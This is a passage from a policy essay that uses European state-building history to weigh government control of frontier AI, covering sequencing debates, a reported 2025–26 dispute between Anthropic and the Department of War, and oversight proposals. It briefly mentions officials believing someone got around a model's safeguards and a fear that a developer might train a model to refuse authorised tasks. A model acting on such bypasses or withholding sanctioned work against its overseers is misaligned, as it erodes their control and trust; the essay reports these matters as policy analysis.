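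Before then, local offices had mostly collected money and spent it locally. Rulers also borrowed by pawning land to nobles, and poor records made it hard to get the land back. In one part of Saxony, about half of the prince's estates were in pawn around 1500. A Chamber helped him collect what people already owed him and keep track of what he owned, but it gave him no new taxes.

Cantoni and colleagues compared each territory before and after it set up a Chamber, using territories without one to account for changes that affected them all. Territories with a Chamber were less likely to disappear through conquest or sale. The yearly risk of disappearing by sale fell by about 84% of its average level. The estimated fall in the yearly risk of conquest, 0.144 percentage points, is too large to take literally because the average risk was only 0.13%. Chambers had no clear effect on whether a ruling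 family died out, as one would expect if territories with Chambers survived because of money rather than luck.

The effect on size built up slowly. Cantoni and colleagues measured size by the logarithm of the number of cities a prince ruled alone. Setting up a Chamber raised this by 0.0696 at first and by another 0.0203 for each decade that followed. After a century, the total is:

0.0696 + (10 × 0.0203) = 0.2726

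The reported increase of about 27% in the number of cities relies on the usual shortcut for reading logarithms, and the exact conversion gives 31%. A prince who would otherwise have ruled ten cities alone would therefore have ruled about thirteen. The initial effect of roughly 7% could easily be due to chance, so nearly all the reliable evidence is for gradual growth.

Much of this growth did not require fighting. After Albertine Saxony set up its Chamber in 1524, the prince spent 700,000 florins over four decades buying estates, villages and lordships. Brandenburg set up its Chamber in 1577. Its elector married his son to Anna of Prussia, which gave the family claims to the duchy of Prussia and Cleves. Completing the two acquisitions cost another 900,000 florins, and Brandenburg also needed soldiers to secure its part of Cleves.

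The rulers who set up Chambers may have been more ambitious and would have expanded anyway. Their territories were larger to begin with, and 56% of the largest tenth in 1521 eventually had a Chamber. To address this, Cantoni and colleagues used the taxes that the Empire demanded for its wars, mainly against the Ottomans. A register of 1521 fixed each territory's share, but the total varied unpredictably. The imperial assembly approved six million guilders in 1566–67, 1.5 million in 1570 and 7.5 million in 1576. A prince who collected his share efficiently could keep the surplus, and rulers were more likely to set up a Chamber when the demands were large.

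None of the territories in the study was directly in the path of the Ottoman campaigns, so the demands gave princes a reason to improve their accounts without also exposing them to invasion. Early modern history is unlikely to offer anything much closer to an experiment. But the register assigned territories unequal shares, and those with large shares may have had other reasons to grow in the same decades.

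### War, disarmament and accountability

Writers on state formation often merge three claims: that war built states, that disarming nobles built states, and that strong states became accountable. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Good evidence supports a modest version of the claim that war built states. Great powers gained much of their land by fighting, and the need to pay for wars led German princes to improve their administration. But war destroyed other states, and it may have discouraged rulers from building tax systems when wars were still cheap to fight.

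Hardly anyone has tested statistically whether disarming nobles built states. Abramson's definition of a state assumes a ruler who already has a near-monopoly on force, and a lord independent enough to collect his own taxes may appear on the map as a separate state. Cederman and colleagues exclude civil wars. Neither study can therefore show what happened when a ruler disarmed his own nobles. Cantoni and colleagues come a little closer, finding that after a century with a Chamber, a territory had about 23% more cities that no rival ruler disputed, but the prince achieved this with better accounts and more money as well as soldiers.

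The castle data are better suited to the question, and they are public. Researchers could use them to test directly whether revenue later grew faster for rulers who took over private castles than for similar rulers who left them alone. For now, the argument for subordinating AI companies relies most on the claim about disarmament, which has the least statistical support of the claims about how states were built.

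The evidence that strong states became accountable is mixed at best. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, limits on a ruler's power can reduce resistance to central taxation, so a ruler who wants a stronger state may have a reason to accept them. Karaman and Pamuk's results for urban economies are consistent with this prediction. In the German territories, however, the Estates could refuse new taxes but did not control the Chambers, and Cantoni and colleagues conclude that these offices helped princes build absolutist states. An earlier version of their paper also found that territories with central tax offices spent more on military buildings only in their core areas, not near the borders, where subjects presumably needed protection most.

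## Should a strong state come before accountability?

The German princes who set up Chambers grew stronger without becoming more accountable. Supporters of the sequencing argument would not be troubled by this, because they think a country should build a strong state first and make it accountable afterwards. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that "authority has to exist before it can be limited."

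If landowners can refuse to pay a tax on large estates that parliament has passed, and police can ignore a court order to stop taking bribes, voters gain little by replacing the government, because the next one will be just as helpless. Francis Fukuyama, in *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) and later work, adds that politicians in a weak state tend to win elections by handing out public jobs and money, and that the recipients then resist reform. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder worry more about war, arguing in *Electing to Fight* (2005) that where courts, parties and the press are weak, leaders who suddenly face elections often compete by stirring up nationalism.

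D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2015), in *State First, Then Democracy*, explain why a democracy that starts with a weak state might never build a strong one. Most people want roads and schools, but each would rather let others pay. A state can solve this problem if it knows who owes what and punishes those who don't pay. But building such a state means monitoring people who would prefer to be left alone, and a democratic government has to respect their preferences. Greece is one of their examples. A 2001 OECD study found that it had trivial penalties for tax evasion and no property register. Around the same time, 35% of Greeks surveyed said that their compatriots cheated on their taxes, the highest figure in Europe.

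D'Arcy and Nistotskaya cite James Madison, who wrote in 1788 that one must first enable a government to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". But the constitution Madison was defending did both at once, giving the federal government the power to tax and dividing its powers among Congress, a president and the courts.

### Who builds the state in the meantime

Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment criticized the sequencing argument in *How Democracies Emerge* (2007). He accepts that weak institutions make democracy harder, but doubts that an autocrat will use the extra time to strengthen them. Impartial courts could rule against the autocrat and his friends, and a capable civil service with its own authority could defy him, yet he can have economic growth without much of either. Carothers therefore recommends gradualism, in which a country allows independent associations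 and newspapers, holds local elections, and widens political competition step by step.

Carothers (2007), in *The Debate on "Sequencing"*, summarises several replies that the *Journal of Democracy* printed that July. Mansfield and Snyder repeated that rapid democratisation can lead to civil war or war between states. Fukuyama pointed to the tension between building a state, which is often violent, and creating liberal institutions. Carothers answered that Mansfield and Snyder had not addressed his central claim. He seems to be right, because showing that early elections are dangerous does not show that postponing them leads to better courts. A supporter of sequencing could still answer that weak democracies don't build good courts either, but that would have to be checked against data.

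Carothers does accept that democratisation needs a state with a minimal ability to function and a monopoly of force. He denies only that it must wait for capable and impartial institutions. If an AI company could defy the armed forces, his argument would give no reason to leave it alone, but it would give a reason to limit the government's power as soon as it took control of the company.

### The narrow corridor

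The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson reject the choice between building a strong state first and building democracy first. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they plot the power of the state against the power of society, meaning ordinary people's ability to organise and resist their rulers. A state much stronger than society becomes despotic. Where society is much stronger, people live under custom and feuds, with no effective state. Liberty develops only in a corridor between these extremes, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

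Inside the corridor, competition between the state and society makes both stronger. A government that collects more taxes provokes people to organise, and organised people demand services that only a more capable government can provide. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

The competition lasts only while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Suppose, for illustration, that the state has 45 units of power and society has 40, and that luck in any dispute adds up to 20 units to one side or the other, with every amount equally likely. Society then wins 37.5% of disputes. If it organises better and gains 5 units, it wins half of them, so the effort is worthwhile. If the state has 80 units instead, society loses every dispute, even after gaining 5 units, so people have no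 reason to try. The state can then neglect them, because nobody is pushing it to improve.

The model therefore predicts that a sudden gain in power by one side can be permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson use Prussia as an example of a country that war pushed out of the corridor towards despotism. If they are right, a government that gained sole control of a country's frontier AI in a few months would differ greatly from one whose power had grown over a century, because its citizens would have had no time to respond. The theory's weakness is that nobody can measure the corridor's edges in advance. Historians know that Prussia left it from what happened to the Prussian Estates.

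AI might also push a country out on the other side, where the state is too weak. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes a slow-moving American government that loses one function after another to private firms. Arbitration by AI replaces the courts, private networks replace the police, and cities turn into company towns. The essay presents this as scenario planning, and some of its dates already look too late. The scenario also fits awkwardly with Acemoglu and Robinson's original theory, because a company that runs a town is not what they mean by society. The town's residents could end up with both a weak government and no power of their own.

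### Testing the order across countries

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya tested their theory with land registers, which tell a government who owns what and therefore who should pay. For each year before a country became a democracy, they gave it between a quarter of a point, for a written register covering part of the territory, and one point, for maps covering most of it. They then added up the years. Sweden used a written register from 1530 and maps from 1628, and became a democracy by their measure in 1914, so its score is:

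(98 × 0.5) + (286 × 1) = 335

They describe Sweden's early register as partial, so by their own rule it should earn 0.25 a year, which would lower Sweden's total to about 311. The error hardly matters, because Sweden would still score far above Greece, at 37, and Senegal, at 0.

Old land registers seem to go with effective government today. The comparison covered between 26 and 66 democracies, depending on the measure. After adjusting for economic development and for the level and length of democracy, a country one standard deviation higher on the land-register index scored about 11 points higher on the PISA school tests and about 5 points lower on a 120-point index of state failure.

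The study offers much less evidence about accountability, because it includes only countries that had been democratic for at least ten years. This excludes any state that built excellent registers and remained a dictatorship. The score also stops growing when democracy begins, so the study cannot compare registers built before democracy with equally good ones built afterwards. *The Lay of the Land*, which follows 85 states from 1789, found that governments became better at collecting information as they extended the right to vote, though not as political competition increased. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that democracy keeps a state at whatever capacity it already has.

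Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues (2021), in *One Road to Riches?*, tested whether economies grow faster when countries build a strong state before democratising, and found little support for the idea. Using data on about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019, they compared countries that democratised under weak and strong states, compared democracies with autocracies among weak states, and grouped national histories by which came first. They also studied Denmark, Fukuyama's shorthand for a rich, stable and democratic country, which built its state first, and Greece, which democratised first. If anything, democracy seemed to help growth even in weak states, though their own summary, *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States* (2022), warns that the findings do not cover civil war or whether democracy lasts.

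In *State First?*, Andersen and Doucette (2020) studied whether democracy lasts in up to 119 countries. They separated two things that people often combine when they talk about a strong state. One is the share of its territory that a government controls, which is fairly close to a monopoly on force. The other is whether officials apply the law impartially. In the model that includes both, a country that scored half the scale higher on impartiality when it first became democratic was about 3 percentage points less likely to lose its democracy in any given year. For example, lowering the yearly risk from 4% to 1% would raise a democracy's chance of surviving for twenty years from 44% to 82%.

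Andersen and Doucette found that control of territory had no reliable effect on whether democracies survived, after adjusting for income and oil. Their estimate was imprecise, so some benefit is still possible. They also found that democracies whose officials became more impartial after the transition were more likely to survive, so a country can still gain from improving its administration later. For a government considering an AI monopoly, the quality of the officials who would run the monopoly may matter more than how completely the government controls the technology.

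Most Latin American countries democratised before they had capable states, and many are still badly governed. The region therefore looks like the best case for the sequencing argument, but in *A Middle-Quality Institutional Trap* (2020), Mazzuca and Munck argue that the order does not explain the bad governance. States and democracies can each produce the other, but they strengthen each other only under favourable conditions. In Latin America, weak states have kept democracy incomplete, and flawed democracy has kept states weak. This argument is similar to the narrow corridor, and it implies that starting with a strong state would not have been enough.

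In *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, Jacob Gerner Hariri found that among 111 countries outside Europe, those with well-developed states before colonisation were more likely to remain autocratic. He thinks this is because these states were strong enough to keep out European settlers and their institutions. That explanation is specific to the colonial period, but his result is a reason not to assume that a strong state will eventually become accountable.

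Møller's *Democracy First or State First?* argues that both sides of the debate are wrong to believe that European states were built centuries before anyone could hold them to account. England's Parliament, for example, was older than its standing army.

### Consolidate now, add checks later

The AI version of the argument is that a government should take control of frontier AI at once and decide later who will supervise it, because theft, war or an uncontrollable system may come soon. Hardly anyone seems to defend the delay as good in itself, and it tends to follow from an emphasis on speed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would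 be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. He trusted the existing constitution and military chain of command more than he trusted the companies, so he expected the project to have some checks from the start.

Huntington argued that authority must exist before it can be limited. That does not support delaying accountability in the United States, where the government can already collect taxes and enforce court orders, so its authority could be limited today. The only real argument for waiting is that designing checks takes time and following them takes even more time.

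In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes checks that could apply to such a project from the start, but takes no position on whether it should exist. Under her proposal, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid each major step. The project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before the project could begin training a large model, move to later stages of training, use the model internally, or give it access to more systems.

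Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected imminent danger. They might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve extending it. For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. An employee who thinks a decision is unsafe can take the case to a panel of three, ideally from outside their chain of command. In the AI project, a representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. An internal auditor would look for failures in the safety work, and a separate team would only estimate risks, so that the people who wanted to continue would not also judge the danger.

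A single project has an advantage here, since it can stop without falling behind a domestic competitor. But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so following her rules would in effect delay AGI. Someone who wants consolidation because time is short would probably drop these rules first.

Her board would also protect the public mainly from accidents, because she limits it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves decisions about using AI against rivals to others in government. She sets aside the wider problem of concentrated power, but she says the project should plan for insiders trying to seize power, and suggests an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Those measures would be little help if the president, who commands the military, were leading the attempt.

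Legal independence can also be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Hadshar and Davidson have doubts about a central project, so they would work on making either one project or several go well instead of pushing for centralisation. This seems sensible, because merging projects later is probably easier than breaking up one that has become very powerful.

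### How long "later" can be

European rulers who escaped their assemblies usually stayed free of them for a long time.

| State | Assembly sidelined | Assembly restored | Years | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1680 | 1719 | 39 | The king died childless during a losing war |
| France | 1614 | 1789 | 175 | The crown was nearly bankrupt |
| Denmark | 1660 | 1849 | 189 | Revolutions abroad and demonstrations in Copenhagen |
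| Brandenburg-Prussia | 1653 | 1848 | 195 | Revolution reached Berlin |

In Sweden, the dead king's sister needed parliament's support to take the throne, so she accepted its terms. In the other three countries, the ruler conceded because he needed money or feared an uprising. None of the four made concessions because they had finished building the state and decided it was time.

A larger survey supports this. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined transitions to democracy since 1800 and concluded that rulers deliberately shared power in at most a third of them. In about two-thirds, rulers lost control through errors, such as calling an election they expected to win or starting a war and losing it. Citizens can't count on a government with very capable AI to make such errors, because it might make fewer of them, or it might become overconfident and make worse ones.

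These rulers did not face regular elections, so the comparison is harsh on a modern democracy. The American nuclear programme is a closer comparison. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in such secrecy that only a few members of Congress knew of it. Checks came later. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, partly because the project's scientists campaigned against leaving it to the army. But the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs, creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants did not get an independent safety board until 1988, and it can only make recommendations. The president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

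The nuclear record gives some support to both sides. A democracy took an emergency weapons project away from the army within about eighteen months of the war's end. But it took more than forty years to let outsiders inspect the factories, and it never limited the decision that mattered most. The scientists had influence because the government still needed them. A project whose AI did most of the research would need its scientists much less, and might eventually depend less on citizens in general.

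Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the United States helped found in 1964, is a more hopeful case. The American member at first held about 61% of the votes, but the founding agreements were temporary and committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. The permanent agreements came into force in 1973 and capped any one member's vote at 40%. The United States had accepted a deadline before its lead was secure, and a global network was of little use without other countries' ground stations and customers. The holder of a worldwide AI monopoly might not need partners in this way, but the holder of a domestic one probably would, since advanced chips currently depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

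This suggests that the timing of a check matters less than who could enforce it. Reporting rules and audit procedures can wait a few months, provided that somebody outside the project can still insist on them. Before consolidation, the companies hold the weights and employ the engineers, and Congress can refuse the money. Once the project has the weights, the staff and the chips, only Congress's power to refuse money is left, so Congress would need to have its terms in place by then. Congress could copy the English Parliament and grant the project money and legal authority for only a year at a time. Congress would also have to control any income from selling AI services, because that income could free the project from Congress, much as customs revenue helped free James II from Parliament.

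## Observed dealings between governments and AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In the year and a half before early December 2026, US officials bought AI from frontier companies, threatened one of them, fought it in court and held back one of its models. By then the government had not taken over a frontier AI company, and Congress had passed no law setting terms for a takeover. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is the best documented of these dealings, because Anthropic sued and the government had to give the court its files.

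### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from facts that neither side disputed. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Department staff used Claude Gov, a special version with looser usage terms than the public gets. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

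These two limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it. The department did not seem to consider the limits dangerous at first, since it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in place, after eighteen months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let their department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

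Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and demanded that Anthropic accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to believe both threats, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

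Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with it. Hegseth then announced the designation and his ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors, but he never carried out his other threat.

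On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal notice the same day.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Congress passed one of them in 2010 because it feared foreign sabotage of military computer systems. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. He must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business.

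In the California court, the government's lawyers gave up nearly all of what Hegseth had announced in February. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal summary, reports that they told the court the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, and that a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system.

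In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation under the 2010 law, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misapplied the law. Their reasons were essentially those in a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. It still argued that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

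Challenges under the other law, passed in 2018, go instead to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation under that law. They thought financial harm to one company mattered less than interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

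Both rulings can stand for now because the courts applied different statutes, but the courts disagree about whether the government was retaliating against Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

Lin seems to have the better argument about sabotage during an operation. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it. This answers Katsas's worry about design less fully, because Anthropic trains each new version and could in principle train one to refuse certain tasks. But the department tests every new version before approving it, and any other supplier could also train a model to refuse tasks.

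On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order.

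For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks both the president's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

### Mythos, Fable and the power to delay a release

The government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. On 17 April, about six weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The Tudors similarly commissioned Lord Bergavenny to recruit men after they had condemned him for retaining them.

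In June the government went further and restricted access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had judged ready for the public. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives the fullest account of the episode, though it relies on press reports and company statements. Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The dispute ended on 30 June, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026).

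It remains unclear who had the authority to decide whether Fable 5 could go on sale. The Cairo Review essay concludes that intelligence agencies, the White House, Anthropic and its cloud provider improvised a decision together. An executive order Trump signed in June did not settle the matter, because it rejected compulsory approval. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. Some executives reportedly think the government now expects this access whether or not the law requires it.

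Trump's later statements on AI were mixed. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Putting an intelligence official in charge of the task force suggests that he sees AI as a security problem, but it has only the powers that existing law gives its members.

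### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals in Congress that would give the government clearer powers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

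Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most in the companies themselves. It would place government evaluators inside them, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would not take effect for eighteen months, longer than the dispute over Claude has lasted so far.

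Amodei asked for something similar in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government that can block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

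Sacks is right that a large company can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. Amodei's position is also more consistent than it may look. He refused to let one department rewrite his contract under threat, and he is asking Congress for rules that would bind every developer. A Tudor lord could likewise have objected to a ruinous fine imposed on him alone while accepting that everyone needed a licence.

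### China's lighter use of a heavier hand

The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has less reason to nationalise its AI companies because it already has so many other ways of directing them, though many people in Washington assume it could nationalise them overnight. The essay calls this approach "state steering". Officials register models before public release, review companies' cybersecurity and data, and influence who gets computing power. They also use procurement and partnerships with state-owned companies to draw private developers into national projects. The current five-year plan provides for model evaluation and government purchases of computing services.

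Chinese leaders have a practical reason not to take over the country's best AI companies. A takeover might drive away engineers and limit the freedom to experiment, and the companies depend on both. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private firms are an important part of the system. According to the essay, Beijing would likely take harder measures if a company became indispensable while resisting guidance, or if there were a war over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

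A few cases show how the Chinese state can steer technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% share in an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with a board seat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That September the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

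No Chinese AI company has fought its government in open court as Anthropic has, so there is no comparable set of emails and sworn statements. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether Chinese executives agree with what officials ask of them or are afraid to refuse. Military work is especially hard to assess. The Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in it, but a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that one of them, DeepSeek, was helping China's military.

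### Licences, contracts and prohibitions

European rulers controlled private force by licensing it, hiring it by contract, prohibiting it, buying out its owners, or absorbing it into the state. Most of the measures governments took toward AI companies in 2025 and 2026 resemble one of these.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Older device |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement with Anthropic | The department cancelled its contracts | Contract |
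| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Hegseth did not carry it out | Contract under compulsion |
| Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon work | In force under the 2018 law | Prohibition |
| Ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it | Prohibition |
| Restriction on Fable 5 | Ended after negotiations | Prohibition |
| Early access under the June order | In force but voluntary | Weak form of licence |
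| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals | Before Congress or in draft | Licence, with a power to prohibit |
| Federal shareholdings in AI companies | Under discussion | Purchase |
| Public takeover | Writers have proposed it | Absorption |
| Chinese registration of models | In force | Licence |

So far the US government has mainly used contracts and prohibitions. Licensing is the main approach proposed in Congress, and nobody in power has tried absorption. This is roughly what the Tudor record would suggest, since the crown both punished selectively and gave permission to people it trusted.

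A Tudor licence named a person, and the crown cared a great deal about who that person was, whereas the MONITOR Act would have officials approve a model. Hegseth's designation was closer to the Tudor practice, because the government ended up defending it by saying that it did not trust Anthropic. Tests of a model's abilities give a company something definite to meet or dispute, but a judgement about its loyalty does not, and officials could easily use such judgements to reward political friends.

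### The argument over public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue on economic grounds that the government should absorb the leading AI companies if investors abandon them. They think the companies may never earn a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while rivals give away models that are only slightly worse. The government would turn the companies' research teams into national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and run their data centres as public utilities. The laboratories could save money by not training several similar models. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

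This proposal has little to do with a monopoly on force and depends on a condition that may never arise, but it resembles Britain's takeover of the failing East India Company in 1858. Several commenters on the essay objected to spending public money on failed companies, and a few did not trust the present administration to run them for the public good. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight by Congress but do not explain how it would keep a president from directing the laboratories for his own purposes.

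Spencer Ackerman treats AI companies as owners of a weapon. Some readers took his earlier column, which called for nationalising the companies, as a plea for a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) answers that the owners should receive nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies. Like Ben Thompson, he regards this as a question of sovereignty, though he comes to that view from the political left.

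Ackerman's legal route is doubtful, because a power to put defence orders first does not obviously include a power to take a company, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Even the East India Company's shareholders kept their guaranteed dividend until 1874. Ackerman also attacks Anthropic's draft bill, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model in advance does not make smaller harms lawful, though he could reasonably argue that the threshold is too high.

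In June, Trump was considering federal shareholdings in AI companies, a step between regulation and full ownership. Officials have reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or a cut of the profits, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. The government set a precedent in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

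In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and shareholdings or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". He argues that in either case officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He thinks these political choices would replace competition, which finds good ideas by letting many firms try different ones. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His objection to shareholdings is stronger than their small size suggests, because the government would own part of companies that it also regulates and buys from, and would have a reason to protect them from competitors in which it held no shares.

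The Cairo Review essay uses "soft nationalization" for something broader, and offers it as a forecast. It expects the US government to gain control in stages while the companies stay in private hands:

1. Officials learn what the companies are doing, through reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. They attach conditions to risky training, to certain releases and to who may use a model.
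3. They build the companies into defence and intelligence work, with secure facilities and priority access to chips and power.

Officials would take over an AI company outright only if these measures failed or a crisis arose, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a model that its developer thought too dangerous to release. They have good reason to stop short of a takeover, which would raise difficult questions about compensation and constitutional rights. The AI industry would probably come to resemble the defence industry, in which private firms depend heavily on a single powerful customer.

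This is the most plausible of the forecasts, and it fits the history of the French army, whose colonels still paid some of their regiments' costs after the crown had taken control of their appointments. It is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any regulation can count as a stage. The Fable 5 restriction supports it, particularly its prediction that control would grow through improvised responses to crises. Trump's refusal in June to require approval and Lin's ruling in August are evidence against it. A clear test would be whether officials give up a power once the alarm that justified it has passed, as they did within weeks with Fable 5.

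### A customer or a sovereign

At the appeals court hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government that disliked Claude could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier that military operations depend on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

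Thayer's argument is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and hire another company, but it does not justify stopping a civilian agency from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it in unrelated work. No ordinary customer could do either, or threaten to compel the sale. But officials kept negotiating after the designation and were soon discussing Mythos with Anthropic. That looks like hard bargaining by people who wanted a better deal, although a ruler gathering power might also threaten first and negotiate later, and European kings often did both.

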